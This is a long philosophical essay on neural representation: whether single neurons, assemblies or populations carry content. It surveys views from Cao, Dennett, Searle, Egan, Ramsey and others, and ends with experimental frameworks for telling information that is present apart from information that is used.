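Signals can mean something even to an organism as small as a bacterium. The philosopher Charles Rathkopf points out that some bacteria release a molecule when enough of their own kind are nearby, and that their neighbours respond by joining them in a film that can keep the colony close to its food. Responding is in a bacterium's evolutionary interest. Most neurons don't divide, so they form no lineages for natural selection to act on, and they have interests only in a very weak sense.

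Cao considered several possible signals, including single spikes, transmitter molecules and spikes across many cells, and several possible receivers. According to Hutto and Myin, in *Evolving Enactivism*, she found it credible to count a neuron as a receiver because of the postsynaptic density, a cluster of proteins on the receiving side of a synapse. But she thought the world of such a receiver would be "claustrophobically small", and that its signals would represent something like "I'm active!" She compared the neuron to the man in John Searle's Chinese Room, who answers messages in Chinese by following rules for handling the characters, without understanding them. A neuron responds to local regularities and rewards, and evolution has coordinated these with what happens outside and with what benefits the animal.

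Whether the conditions are met depends on the receiver. In the dark, a photoreceptor in the eye releases transmitter continuously, and light reduces the release. The photoreceptor connects to bipolar cells, some of which become more active when the transmitter drops and some less. Neither kind gains anything by its response. If a heron's shadow crosses a frog's retina and the frog escapes, the bipolar cells survive, but so does every other cell in the frog, whatever it did. The response also isn't very flexible, because although a bipolar cell adapts to the general level of light, the same drop in transmitter otherwise has much the same effect on it each time.

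A motor neuron in the spinal cord does a little better, because its spikes make muscle fibres contract, which helps move the body. Its response to one input also depends on the others, including signals from the brain that make it more or less likely to fire. But it can only make its own muscle fibres contract more or less. Whether that helps the animal depends on what many other motor neurons are doing, since the same contraction could bring food to the mouth or knock it away.

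The middle temporal area (MT) of the primate cortex, which is involved in seeing motion, is much more flexible. Depending on the task, its signals can contribute to an eye movement, a reach or no movement at all. But MT can't obtain anything without eyes and muscles. Cao accepts that brain areas may exchange minimal semantic information, although only whole organisms are both flexible and competent to act.

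Cao's conclusion depends on how strictly one reads "competent". It can't require that the receiver be able to act now, because a completely paralysed person can still understand speech. One could answer that the person's brain became competent earlier, when the body could move. But if a history of useful action is enough, a defender of Millikan's theory can claim that the bipolar cell has one too. Animals with such cells survived because the cells responded to light, so the drop in transmitter could mean "it is brighter here". In Cao's favour, the animals benefited rather than the cell, and this meaning would still make no difference to anything the cell itself can detect or gain.

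The neuron may also not be the right unit to ask about. According to *Signaling in the Brain* (2022), synapses fit the description of senders and receivers of spikes better than neurons do, and glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, might also send signals.

### The neuron without an axon

In *Neural Representation and the Cortical Code*, deCharms and Zador (2000) propose that a neural representation has both content and function. Its content is the information someone can decode from the signal, and its function is the effect the signal can have on cognition and behaviour. They imagine two neurons in MT that respond identically to every stimulus, but one has no axon, or output fibre. An experimenter would get the same information from both, but only the neuron with an axon represents anything to the organism, because the other one's spikes affect nothing.

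How a signal is used can also limit what it represents. In another example from deCharms and Zador, a neuron responds to complex features of sounds, but while the animal sleeps, the neuron's signal only contributes to a startle reflex that any loud noise triggers. They argue that to the sleeping animal, the neuron represents only the onset of a loud noise.

Random variation can help to show which of the two MT neurons affects the animal's response. Suppose both fire 20 spikes on average for a certain stimulus, but vary independently. On one trial the connected neuron fires 24 spikes and the unconnected one 18, and on the next they fire 17 and 22. If the animal's response is stronger on the first trial, it has followed the connected neuron. If the two neurons always varied together, an experimenter would have to disturb one of them to find out which affected the response.

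A signal can also affect behaviour without representing anything. A pacemaker neuron might fire at a constant ten spikes per second and synchronise a circuit that would fail without it. Because its firing is unrelated to the stimulus or the response, deCharms and Zador count it as part of the computation but not of the representation. The heart cells that follow running speed are a harder case for them. Slowing these cells would slow the runner, so they seem to have both content and function, unless one can explain how using a signal differs from merely depending on its effects.

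DeCharms and Zador also say that what a cell represents depends on the transformation being studied. A cone may represent the brightness of one point when we study how its target cell turns brightness into a contrast signal. It doesn't explicitly represent upward motion, because many stimuli excite it without anyone seeing such motion. An MT neuron whose firing follows both the direction of movement and the animal's perception probably does. The cone fails Cao's stricter conditions, because its target cell gains nothing by producing a contrast signal. The two accounts also answer different questions, since deCharms and Zador explain when a scientist may call a cell's activity a representation within an organism but don't claim that the next cell has access to its content.

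### Readers and their inputs

A receiver can at least determine which spikes belong together. In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that a strongly interconnected group of neurons, a "cell assembly", represents a distinct cognitive entity. But it has been hard to decide which neurons belong to an assembly and how long it lasts. *Neural syntax* (Buzsáki, 2010) suggests defining an assembly by its effect on a "reader", which in the simplest case is a single neuron. An assembly is then a group of cells whose spikes arrive within the reader's integration window and together make it fire. The cells don't have to be connected to each other.

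The time constant that sets this window is about 10 to 30 milliseconds for the main cells of the waking cortex. In recordings from the rat hippocampus, researchers best predicted when a neuron would fire by counting other neurons' spikes over periods of similar length, with a median of 23 milliseconds. Buzsáki takes the match as evidence that neurons fire together for just long enough to make their readers fire. That is plausible, but a match in timing doesn't by itself show that any reader used the spikes.

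Boucly, Pompili and colleagues (2022) provide more direct evidence. They noted that Buzsáki's framework lacked experimental support, and reported that assemblies activate reader neurons. The activation depended on the assembly as a whole and was selective but flexible.

An assembly in this sense can be different for different readers. If one neuron fires in response to spikes from cells 1, 5 and 9, and also to spikes from cells 2, 6 and 10, the two patterns are equivalent for that neuron. Another neuron might respond only to the first. Buzsáki calls an assembly "meaningful" from the reader's viewpoint, but here that means only that it affects whether the reader fires. The assembly's identity doesn't depend on anything in the outside world.

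Edwards (2016) argues in *Distinguishing Representations as Origin and Representations as Input* that an individual cell can have much more than this. A neon sign may represent a drink, but it works as a representation only if its light reaches someone in the street. Edwards calls the pattern at the source a representation-as-origin and the pattern that arrives a representation-as-input. In the brain, the representation-as-origin is a distributed pattern of firing cells, and the representation-as-input is a pattern of signals that arrive together in one neuron's dendrites, the branches that receive its inputs.

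No cell receives the whole of a distributed pattern. In Edwards's example, 73,456 of a million cells in the visual cortex are active when a person looks at a scene. Only 6,228 of them might send branches to each cell in one group in the temporal lobe, and 18,992 to each cell in a group in the prefrontal cortex. Silent cells also matter, because a missing signal can change what the others convey. One pattern of firing therefore produces many different inputs, and Edwards concludes that the brain contains very many representations at once. The active cells in a person's visual cortex may form lines like the tree trunks the person is looking at, but the likeness has no effect, because no cell receives information about where the others are.

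Edwards and Cao disagree about whether the receiver's response helps to determine what a signal means. Edwards argues that it can't, because a cell has access only to its inputs, and its effects on other cells are not among them. This is a good reason to leave the response out of an account of what the cell has access to, but it doesn't refute teleosemantic theories, on which the receiver doesn't need access to content. Edwards's own theory doesn't explain how an input comes to be about the world. If a neuron in a dish received exactly the same pattern of transmitter as a neuron in the brain of someone looking at a fox, nothing at its dendrites would distinguish the two cases.

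### Is Shannon information free of meaning?

Rathkopf thinks it is too simple to describe single neurons only in terms of Shannon information, the statistical kind, and reserve meaning for organisms. Almost everything in a connected brain correlates with something else, so a correlation alone explains little about how the brain works. When researchers report that a neuron transmits a certain number of bits per second, they usually mean to describe how well it performs. A cell that responds to motion would seem useless if they tested it with still pictures, so they have to choose stimuli that suit its function. They often assume that the right stimulus is the one the cell carries most information about. Others have suggested that evolution maximised information per unit of energy instead, which could lead to a different choice.

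The amount of information can also depend on the receiver. Rathkopf describes a picture file with a hidden message that tells an attacker either to strike or to wait. The modem that downloads the file handles millions of bits, but for the attacker the file may contain only one bit. He concludes that a neuron's information rate describes the performance of a component in a larger system that does process semantic information. This doesn't imply that any one spike train has a particular meaning, so he can agree with Cao about single neurons.

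Rathkopf's argument doesn't affect the calculation of mutual information between a stimulus and a spike count, which gives the same result whether or not either of them means anything. Meaning becomes relevant when someone treats high mutual information as something the cell has achieved.

### Spikes as actions

In *Rate vs. timing (XIV) The neural "code"*, Brette argues that neural activity is an action and not a representation. He contrasts spikes with the pigments of a painting, which stay on the canvas for anyone to look at. A spike is brief, and the neuron sends it to other cells, which change as a result. A receiving neuron is influenced by the spike but doesn't observe it, so Brette thinks it is a mistake to treat spikes as something to be read.

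Brette describes what happens at a synapse well, but his conclusion is too strong, because an action can also be a signal. A beaver's tail slap, for example, acts on other beavers and is also an alarm. Spikes could likewise be both if their receivers met the right conditions. Brette's description does show that one can explain what a spike does to the next cell without assuming that the spike has content.

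Hutto and Myin extend Cao's conclusion about single neurons to all neural activity. In their view, brains are sensitive to things in the world and influence what organisms do, but no part of a brain sends or receives even minimal content. Cao allows that brain areas have minimal content. Hutto and Myin deny this because they reject classic teleosemantics, so her argument about neurons doesn't support their broader claim. They also warn against treating information as a substance that the brain picks up and passes on. In a comment on their article, Eric Thomson replied that physiologists measure information all the time, and that psychology has a poor record when it ignores internal states that carry information.

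### Neurons as small people

*I, NEURON* (Nizami, 2017) examined more than 90 papers on sensory neurons and found that they describe single cells as recognising, deciding, reporting and identifying. As early as 1959, the physiologist Theodore Bullock compared a neuron to a military general who must deliver an unequivocal answer. Nizami considers such language absurd. The "observer" that researchers describe as reading the spikes is actually the laboratory staff, who know the stimuli and do the calculations.

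This is a version of the homunculus objection. If a person can recognise a face only because a neuron recognises it, the neuron's recognition still has to be explained. Brette raises the same objection to the idea that neurons fire so that the rest of the brain can look at the result. Some of the language Nizami collected is harmless, since people also say that an alarm detects smoke without thinking of it as a person. Such language is more misleading when it suggests a mechanism. Nizami quotes researchers who assumed that one group of neurons must decode another's signals for information to pass between them, although a cell can respond to its inputs without reconstructing a stimulus. Nizami also concludes that applying information theory to neurons is incorrect, but an experimenter can measure how much a response depends on a stimulus without supposing that the neuron is conscious or knows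 the result.

Barack and Jaegle (2019), in *Codes, Functions, and Causes*, defend explanations that divide a mental ability among the parts of the brain. At each step, the parts must have fewer psychological properties than the whole they explain, until the simplest parts have none. For example, a circuit that distinguishes small moving things from the background might explain how a frog catches prey, and the circuit might be explained by cells that fire when enough inputs arrive together, without recognising anything. Edwards adds that the threat of a regress is not a special objection to receivers inside the brain, because if a whole brain can receive a representation without a regress, a part of it may be able to as well.

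Brette argued that function belongs to the organism as a system and can't meaningfully be ascribed to its components. Barack and Jaegle answer that biologists ascribe functions to components all the time, as when they say that the heart circulates blood and the kidneys clean it. A part can share the goals of the whole, and it can also have a function simply because of the causal role it plays in a larger system.

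Brette's other argument is that the parts of a brain act on each other in circles, somewhat like the parts of a tent, which jointly hold it up. Tracing a signal from an input through an encoder and a decoder to an output may therefore misrepresent how the brain works. In his 2019 reply to commentators, Brette insists that the organisation of its processes explains such a system, not single components or pairs of them. Barack and Jaegle think that circular systems can still consist of simpler relations between pairs of parts, and that step-by-step models often approximate them well. They are right that parts of a circular system can have functions, as the heart does even though it depends on the organs it supplies. But having a function doesn't imply having content. The heart circulates blood without representing it, and a neuron could likewise help an animal see a fly without any of its inputs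 meaning "fly" to the neuron.

### What remains true of populations

Many claims about groups of neurons don't depend on whether single cells have access to the outside world. A population in V1 can carry information about orientation, and a group of spikes can make a particular neuron fire. A pattern of firing can also represent a bar to the monkey even if no single cell's spikes mean anything, just as the word "cat" refers to a cat although its letters don't each stand for part of one.

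Mitchell's essay in The Transmitter gives a reason to look for content at this level. He thinks the circuits that interpret neural representations are sensitive to large-scale patterns rather than to the exact spikes that make them up. If a circuit responds to the total firing of 1,000 similar cells, silencing one of them changes the total by about 0.1%, which may have no effect. But being sensitive to a large pattern doesn't make a circuit competent in Cao's sense, since each of its cells still receives only transmitter.

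If Cao is right, we have to give up the idea that each neuron represents a small piece of the world and that a population represents the sum of these pieces. A separate problem is that a sum does not specify how its pieces are related. Suppose one assembly stands for a man, one for a dog, one for a car, and one for sitting in something. All four would be active whether the man sat in the car next to the dog or the dog sat in the car next to the man. Brette points out that the order in which assemblies become active might distinguish such cases, as word order does in a sentence. Buzsáki's readers with longer integration windows could respond to such sequences. They would still be responding to the order of spikes, and only what the animal did next could connect that order with a man, a dog and a car.

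## Whether content exists apart from an interpreter

A scientist who says that a frog's neurons represent food chose the word "food" and could have chosen another. Some philosophers conclude that the contents of brain states are observer-relative, meaning that a state has its content only given an outside interpreter's knowledge or purposes. Others hold that many contents are organism-relative, so that a state has them through its role in the animal whether or not anyone studies the animal. People in this dispute often run together three claims:

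- Content is relative to a system. The same state could have a different content, or none, in a different system.
- Scientists ascribe content for a purpose. When several contents fit a state, they mention the one that helps with what they want to explain.
- Observers invent content. If nobody interpreted the state, it would have no content.

An example from Dennett's *True Believers* (1981) helps to separate dependence on the system from dependence on an observer. A thermostat's control mechanism could be used to regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. Suppose the mechanism has a state called LOW, which a sensor turns on and which closes a switch. In a living room, LOW comes on below 18 degrees and starts the boiler. In a tank, it comes on when the water is less than 50 centimetres deep and opens a valve. If LOW has a content, it concerns temperature in the room and depth in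 the tank, so the content is relative to the system. But an observer can't change that content by reinterpreting LOW. Someone who thinks LOW in the tank is about cold will expect heating the water to turn LOW off and close the valve, but it won't.

Much in nature is relative to a system without depending on an interpreter. The transmitter acetylcholine makes a leg muscle contract but slows the heart, and it did so before anyone knew about it. One could still argue that the thermostat's content comes from the people who built it, but showing that the content is relative to a system would not be enough.

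An explanation can also serve someone's purpose without being invented. When a car with worn tyres slides off an icy road, a mechanic may blame the tyres and the road authority may blame the ice. Each names the cause they can do something about, but both causes were there before anyone looked.

### From many correlates to an interpreter

The argument that observers do invent content goes like this:

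1. Every internal state correlates with many things.
2. Nothing physical in the system selects one of them as the content.
3. So if the state has one definite content, an interpreter selected it.
4. So the content is the interpreter's and not the state's own.

Nobody in this debate denies that internal states correlate with many things. Teleosemanticists think something physical, the state's function, determines which of those things it represents. Others think nothing physical determines this, and that the state has no definite content at all.

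Selecting a content is also different from creating one. An interpreter who wants to explain how frogs stay alive may prefer "food" to "small dark moving thing". But they can't reasonably choose "heron", because herons don't usually cause the firing, and the frog responds to the firing by snapping, not fleeing. The interpreter picks from a short list determined by the frog and its surroundings. Anyone who claims that observers invent content would have to show that no such list exists. John Searle comes close to arguing this about computation.

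### Searle and the wall that runs a program

Searle's Chinese Room argument concerns whether a program's symbols mean anything to the machine that runs it. *Searle, Syntax, and Observer Relativity* (1996) distinguishes this from his later argument, which concerns whether the machine has symbols in the first place. As Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, points out, the standard definition of computation mentions symbols such as 0 and 1 but no physical properties. He takes from the philosopher Ned Block the example of a circuit with two voltage levels, 4 and 7 volts. Only convention determines which level counts as 1. Suppose such a circuit puts out 7 volts only when both of its inputs are at 7 volts:

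| Inputs (volts) | Output (volts) | If 7 volts counts as 1 | If 7 volts counts as 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 and 4 | 4 | 0 and 0 give 0 | 1 and 1 give 1 |
| 4 and 7 | 4 | 0 and 1 give 0 | 1 and 0 give 1 |
| 7 and 7 | 7 | 1 and 1 give 1 | 0 and 0 give 0 |

If 7 volts counts as 1, the circuit computes "and", because the output is 1 only when both inputs are. If 7 volts counts as 0, it computes "or", because one input of 1 is enough. The voltages don't determine which of these functions the circuit computes.

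Searle argues that on the standard definition of computation, the wall behind him is running WordStar, a word processor, because some pattern of molecule movements in the wall has the same structure as the program. He concedes that a stricter definition could probably exclude the wall, for instance by requiring certain causal relations between the states. But he thinks a deeper problem would remain, since nobody can discover 0s and 1s in the physics. Similarly, an object found in nature might be shaped like a chair, but it functions as a chair only relative to someone who regards or uses it as one.

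Searle doesn't think minds are observer-relative in this way. When he sees a car coming towards him, electrochemical processes in his brain cause a visual experience, and the experience is about the car whatever anyone else says. Philosophers call this aboutness "intentionality", and Searle considers it intrinsic to such experiences. He therefore rejects, for conscious states, the premise that nothing physical selects a content. Preston points out that if content is intrinsic to a state and computation is not, no computation can be enough to give a state content.

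One reply to Searle, also used against the homunculus objection, is that we can divide the task into steps too simple to need an interpreter. A computer might multiply six by eight by adding six repeatedly, and add by changing binary digits. Searle answers that someone still has to treat the voltages as digits. He is right, but the interpreter has little freedom, because we have to predict the same voltages whether we read the circuit as "and" or "or". We can also describe how a frog's cells affect its tongue without labelling any spike a 1 or a 0. Searle would agree, and he thinks this biological description is all the explanation we need. He cites the work of Lettvin and colleagues on the frog's eye as a purely anatomical and physiological explanation, although they were tempted to call some of the fibres "bug perceivers".

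Searle's exception for conscious minds is harder to defend. The experience of seeing a car depends on the car, the light from it and activity in the retina. Searle compares the experience to digestion, as a concrete event that biology produces, but this doesn't explain why the experience is about the car and not the light. He needs something physical to select the content but doesn't specify what. The exception also covers a frog's prey-detecting cell only if the cell contributes to an experience.

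### Dennett's patterns

Dennett gives interpreters a larger role than Searle does, but he doesn't think they decide what the contents are. He describes three strategies for predicting what a system will do. In the physical stance, we apply the laws of physics. In the design stance, we assume the system will work as designed, as we do when we set an alarm clock. In the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. Dennett holds that we can choose whether to adopt this stance, but that whether it succeeds is an objective fact. In his view, any system whose behaviour it predicts reliably and in detail really has beliefs.

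Dennett answers the objection that the stance works for anything by excluding cases where it adds no predictive power, such as a lectern. We could suppose that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and correctly predict that it won't move, but we already knew that it would stay put.

But whether a system has content might depend on how clever the interpreter is. Dennett imagines Martians who can predict every human movement from physics alone, including exactly how a stockbroker's fingers will move when he orders 500 shares of General Motors. They miss a real pattern if they don't see that many other movements, or another broker, would have had the same effect on the market.

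Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, defines such patterns more precisely. A pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone ever finds it. For example, listing the colour of every dot in a picture of 900 black or white dots, in ten rows of 90, takes 900 bits. If the dots mostly form alternating black and white bars, it can be much shorter to describe the bars and list the dots that don't fit. When 1% of the dots are wrong, the most efficient list of exceptions takes about 73 bits. When 25% are wrong, it takes about 730, and when half are wrong, it takes 900, so describing the bars saves nothing.

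This is a good answer to the claim that interpreters invent patterns, but Dennett makes a concession that weakens it. Two people, Brown and Jones, might interpret the same woman, Ella, differently and make different predictions about her. Each is sometimes wrong and treats those cases as noise. Over the years they might do equally well, and Dennett thinks that no deeper fact would then determine what Ella really believed. The choice between the two patterns would be up to the observer. He adds that both patterns would still be objectively there, and that such ties are negligible in practice for systems as complex as people. As he adds sensors and abilities to the thermostat, it would work in fewer places, so fewer interpretations fit it. Which contents a system has then depends mostly on how it connects with its surroundings, although for Dennett those connections never quite reduce the candidates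 to one.

Millhouse (2021) finds it unclear how realist Dennett's view is, and proposes a stricter test. A system has a pattern to the extent that a short program can translate the system's physical states into it. The wall would presumably fail this test. A translation from its molecules to the steps of WordStar would have to list the matches almost one by one, so the translation itself would be supplying the structure of WordStar.

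Dennett's account is less helpful for single brain states, because he attributes beliefs to a whole agent based on what the agent does. We can successfully predict that a frog will snap at flies without knowing which of its cells, if any, represents a fly.

### Egan's gloss

In *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, Frances Egan treats vehicles, the internal states that carry content, as real and content itself as pragmatic. She uses two mappings to describe a system that adds. One groups the system's physical states into the structures that matter for its behaviour, and the other assigns numbers to those structures. If the structures for 2 and 3 always cause the structure for 5, the system computes sums. Egan thinks these structures are as real as genes, which biologists also identify by what they do.

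Her main example is David Marr's theory of vision, in which an early stage smooths the image and computes how the light intensity changes from point to point. Leaving out the smoothing, and taking a single row of points, the computation is roughly

f(x − 1) − 2f(x) + f(x + 1)

where f(x) is the intensity at point x. For six points with intensities of 10, 10, 10, 50, 50 and 50, the four inner points give 0, 40, −40 and 0. The change of sign marks the place where the intensity jumps.

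The numbers are what Egan calls mathematical content. In her view, a complete theory specifies the function, the steps and structures that compute it, and some facts about the environment, such as that intensity often jumps at the edges of objects. Those facts explain why computing this function helps an animal find edges. Saying that a state represents an edge adds what Egan calls a gloss, an informal description that connects the theory with the ability it was supposed to explain. She applies this to the frog as well, using "fly" to explain the frog's place in its environment and "small dark moving thing" to explain how its vision works.

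Egan therefore accepts both premises of the argument for observer-relativity, but in her account only everyday content depends on the interpreter, while the structures and their causal roles do not. In *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, a summary of her 2025 book, she adds that the same kind of state could have had different content or none, and that no special relation connects a state with what it is about. She now considers it pointless to ask whether neurons really represent particular numbers. The book compares mathematical content to measurement, since a stone that weighs seven grams has no deep relation to the number seven.

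Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, wonders whether something so thin deserves to be called content, and objects to Egan's reasons for treating everyday content as a gloss. We can't say exactly what a toad's neurons represent, but that doesn't show that they represent nothing, or that their content depends on our interests. It also doesn't matter that the same state might have meant something else elsewhere. A barometer can serve as an altimeter or a tyre gauge, and in each use it measures something in particular. This seems right, because what a state represents can depend on the system it is part of without being invented by an interpreter.

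Egan's better argument doesn't depend on indeterminacy. If the function, the mechanism and the environment explain why an animal finds edges and why it sometimes fails, saying that a neural state represents an edge adds nothing to the explanation. William Bechtel has objected that neuroscientists who study place cells are trying to find out what the cells represent, not just adding a gloss to their results. Egan replies that once they know what makes the cells fire and how the firing affects navigation, the theoretical work is done. She grants that talk of content can guide the search for the mechanism.

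A reader of the summary questioned whether theory and gloss can be separated, since a scientist who looks for a "prey-catching mechanism" has already interpreted the frog. Egan answered that what needs explaining involves content, but the explanation doesn't have to. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, say the two halves of her view fit together uneasily. On her account, a structure counts as a representation only if some mapping assigns it a content, so even if the structure exists without us, its status as a representation depends on us. In *Author’s Reply to Mace and Roskies*, she denies that this makes the view unstable. Scientists want their theories to hold in environments where a particular gloss would no longer apply, which is a reason to keep theory and gloss apart in any science.

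The free-energy principle describes living systems as if they reduced their uncertainty about the causes of their sensory signals. *Is the free-energy principle a formal theory of semantics?* (Ramstead, Friston and Hipólito, 2020) uses the principle to give another deflationary reading of content. The paper starts from Egan's idea that only mathematical content is explanatory, but concludes that the same mathematics assigns contents to an organism's internal states.

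### Ramsey's job description

William Ramsey argues in *Representation Reconsidered* (2007) that even if something physical selects one correlate of a state, we still need to know what the state does that makes it a representation and not just a cause. Skin darkens in the sun, for example, but nobody thinks that a tan represents sunlight. Ramsey calls this demand the job description challenge.

Ramsey thinks that many supposed representations fail the challenge. They rest on what he calls the receptor notion, on which a state represents whatever regularly and reliably causes it. Akagi's *Representation Re-construed* gives Ramsey's examples, including edge-detecting cells in V1, fly detectors in frogs and the mechanism that closes a Venus flytrap. According to Sprevak's review, Ramsey would redescribe such states as causal relays, and expects scientists to carry on much as before without calling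 them representations. By contrast, when a system solves a problem by running a model of it, we can explain its success only if we treat its states as standing for parts of the problem. Ramsey thinks that many classical computer models of the mind meet the challenge this way, according to the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

Ramsey's positive standard for representation may be too easy to meet. He describes a toy car that gets through a winding tunnel because a rudder follows a groove with the same shape as the tunnel. He counts the groove as a representation, but the car can't follow any other track. Egan reports François Tonneau's objection that by this standard a key represents a lock.

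One could answer by requiring more flexibility, as Ward (2026) does for directive states, which aim at an outcome, as goals do. On this proposal, they count as representations only if they can help to bring the outcome about through different kinds of behaviour. If the same state leads a rat to food whether it has to run, climb or swim, knowing which outcome the state is for helps to explain what the rat does. This knowledge would add nothing if the state always produced the same leg movement. *Representation Re-construed* instead defends the receptor notion, but restricts it to systems that scientists construe as organisms. This would exclude many of the absurd cases, but whether a system has representations would again depend partly on how scientists interpret it.

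Ramsey isn't opposed to representations in general. *Defending Representation Realism* (Ramsey, 2021) argues that deflationary views such as Egan's either misdescribe scientific practice or amount to realism or to eliminativism, the view that science should drop representations altogether.

### Have experimenters observed representations?

Thomson and Piccinini (2018), in *Neural Representations Observed*, think that philosophers have wrongly treated representations as things that scientists only postulate. Biologists once disagreed about whether the nervous system consists of separate cells, and better stains and microscopes settled the matter. Thomson and Piccinini believe that experimenters have since observed and manipulated representations too. For a sensory signal to count as one, it has to meet three conditions:

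- It carries information about some state outside the system.
- A range of similar signals maps systematically onto a range of similar outside states.
- The system uses the signals to guide its behaviour.

A motor signal concerns a future outside state that the signal has to help bring about. If the brain sends a command to pick up an orange and the hand misses, the error is in the execution. Thomson and Piccinini add a teleosemantic definition of content, under which the system has the function of producing such informative signals. They therefore reject the premise that nothing physical determines which content a signal has.

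There is good evidence that many neural signals meet these conditions, but meeting them may not be enough to have content. The frog's fibres carry information about food and small dark moving things, and both kinds of information help to guide the tongue, so the conditions don't determine which of the two the fibres represent. Thomson and Piccinini can reply that their examples are at least about something in a narrow range, and that experimenters already agree to call such signals representations. But the neuroscientists Favela and Machery surveyed neither agreed nor disagreed, on average, when asked about a particular case.

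Facchin argues in *Neural Representations Unobserved* that nobody has observed structural representations, a more demanding kind of neural representation that works like a map or model. Facchin adopts Paweł Gładziejewski's analysis, which has four conditions. The vehicle must be structurally similar to its target, the similarity must guide the system's actions, it must be able to do so when the target is absent, and the system must be able to detect its errors.

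The required similarity has two parts. Each part of the vehicle corresponds to exactly one part of the target, and one relation between the vehicle's parts corresponds to one relation in the target:

if v₁ R v₂, then t₁ R* t₂

On a map of Europe, v₁ and v₂ could be the dots for Paris and Rome, R the relation "above", and R* the relation "north of". The map fails if one dot stands for both cities, or if the dot for Rome is above the dot for Paris.

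A single neuron with an ordinary tuning curve can fail. For example, a V1 cell that responds equally to bars leaning left and right is like a map with one dot for two cities. Populations are less ambiguous, but Facchin concludes that neuronal maps and the spaces of activity that populations form also fail.

Thomson and Piccinini could accept this and keep their claim, because a systematic mapping between similar signals and similar states doesn't have to be one-to-one. Facchin could reply that without a one-to-one mapping, the content becomes ambiguous again. Facchin also argues that a representation involves both a vehicle and a target, so someone who looks only at the brain can at best observe the vehicle, not the whole representation.

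### Hutto and Myin without content

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin accept that physical facts don't determine what a state represents. They conclude that basic cognition, such as perceiving and reaching for things, has no content, rather than that an interpreter supplies it. They argue that correlation can't produce content, even when combined with biological functions. A state whose function is to respond to flies can fail to do so, but that doesn't make it false, just as a heart that fails to pump isn't false. They call explaining how content could arise from correlations and functions the hard problem of content.

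The difficulty for them is behaviour that seems to depend on things that aren't present, such as a rat's choice of a route through corridors it can't see. They can answer that past exploration changed the rat's place cells in ways that help it choose, and that this doesn't require the cells' activity to be true or false. If the explanation works without truth and falsity, it resembles Egan's theory without the gloss. She sees the gloss as a way to keep content without having to solve the hard problem. *Deflating deflationism about mental representation* draws the opposite conclusion, that if content explains nothing, the main reason for positing mental representations disappears. Both sides may be describing the same theory, and they disagree about whether the word "represents" is still worth using.

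### What an experiment could change

Experiments can test whether a state meets a stated condition. If Facchin's analysis applies to the rat's map, the rat should do worse as its place cells match the maze less closely. An experimenter who could disturb that match by a known amount could test this, even while the rat is only planning its route. One could test Ward's condition by flooding the maze and seeing whether the state that guided the rat to food when it ran also guides it when it swims. One can test Dennett's view by comparing how often rival interpretations predict what the animal does. Measurements of how later cells use a signal provide evidence about whether Thomson and Piccinini's conditions hold in a given case.

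Like the disagreement between Millikan and Neander, other disagreements would remain even if we knew every spike and connection in the frog and what it would do in any situation. Egan would still ask what we wanted to explain, and Hutto and Myin would still deny that the signal means anything. These philosophers could all make the same predictions about the frog's neurons and behavior. It is less clear whether this knowledge would settle Searle's claim about conscious experience, because no agreed test shows from the physical facts alone what an experience is about.

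No recording settles which concept of representation to use, but there are still reasons to prefer one over another. We can ask whether a concept wrongly counts a tan as a representation, whether it allows for mistakes, and whether it helps explain anything that the mechanism alone does not. Someone studying how the frog's retina works loses little by treating content as a gloss. The rat that runs into a new wall gives us more reason to speak of truth and falsity, although Egan could describe the mismatch between map and maze without calling it falsehood.

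## How brain experiments separate information that is present from information that is used

To find out whether a monkey uses certain cells to see motion, an experimenter can stimulate the cells and check whether the monkey's judgement changes. Decoding the direction of motion from the same cells doesn't show this, because the decoder would work just as well even if no other cell received their signals. Two frameworks from 2026 sort experiments by what they can establish.

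### Sensitive, specific, invariant and functional

Pohl and colleagues explain their framework with an imagined experiment in which a participant looks at apples and decides whether to eat them. The feature of interest, s, is ripeness, and n stands for other features, such as colour. The neural response is r, and the participant's choice is b. Three of the framework's four "dimensions" relate the response to the features:

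sensitivity = I(s; r) / H(s)

specificity = I(s; r) / H(r)

invariance = 1 − I(n; r | s) / H(r | s)

H is uncertainty and I is mutual information, as before. I(n; r | s) is the information the response carries about the other features once we know the ripeness. All three measures run from 0 to 1. Sensitivity is high if an observer can infer the ripeness from the response, and specificity is high if ripeness explains most of the variation in the response. Invariance to colour is high if, among equally ripe apples, colour makes little difference to the response.

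Suppose half of the apples are ripe and the response has four equally common levels, 1 or 2 for an unripe apple and 3 or 4 for a ripe one. The level always indicates whether the apple is ripe, so the sensitivity is 1. But the response's entropy, H(r), is two bits, and only one of them concerns ripeness, so the specificity is 0.5. The invariance to lighting depends on what causes the variation within each pair of levels. It is 1 if the cause is random noise, and 0 if bright light always produces the higher level of each pair.

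An experimenter who leaves out an important feature can easily get the wrong answer. Suppose 80% of ripe apples and 20% of unripe ones are red, and the response depends only on colour. Its sensitivity to ripeness is still about 0.28. Pohl and colleagues therefore also define conditional sensitivity, I(s; r | n) / H(s | n), which is zero here because apples of the same colour produce the same response. In one experiment, monkeys viewed clouds of dots, and their neurons carried information about the number of dots even when density, shape and covered area stayed the same. Whether the parietal cortex represents number is still controversial, partly because a brain-scanning study found that the number an area responded to most depended on the size of the items.

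These measures help with the problem that the retina carries at least as much information about faces as the face cells do. Sensitivity can't increase from one stage of processing to the next, but specificity and invariance can. Face cells may carry less information about faces than the retina does and still be a better candidate for representing faces, because less of their activity depends on lighting or position.

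The fourth dimension is functionality. A response is functional if later processes get their information about the feature from it. Ideally, an experimenter tests this by changing the response while keeping the stimulus and task the same, then looking for a change in behaviour or later neural activity. Statistics alone can't establish this causal role. If activity spills over from the area that guides the choice into a neighbouring area, the neighbour's activity will also depend on ripeness and predict whether the participant eats the apple, even if it doesn't affect the choice.

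### Present, usable and used

Baker and colleagues ask what people in neuroscience, computer science and philosophy mean when they say that representations are useful. They distinguish whether an internal state carries information, whether that information is useful for the system's goals, whether it is in a usable format, and whether the system actually uses it.

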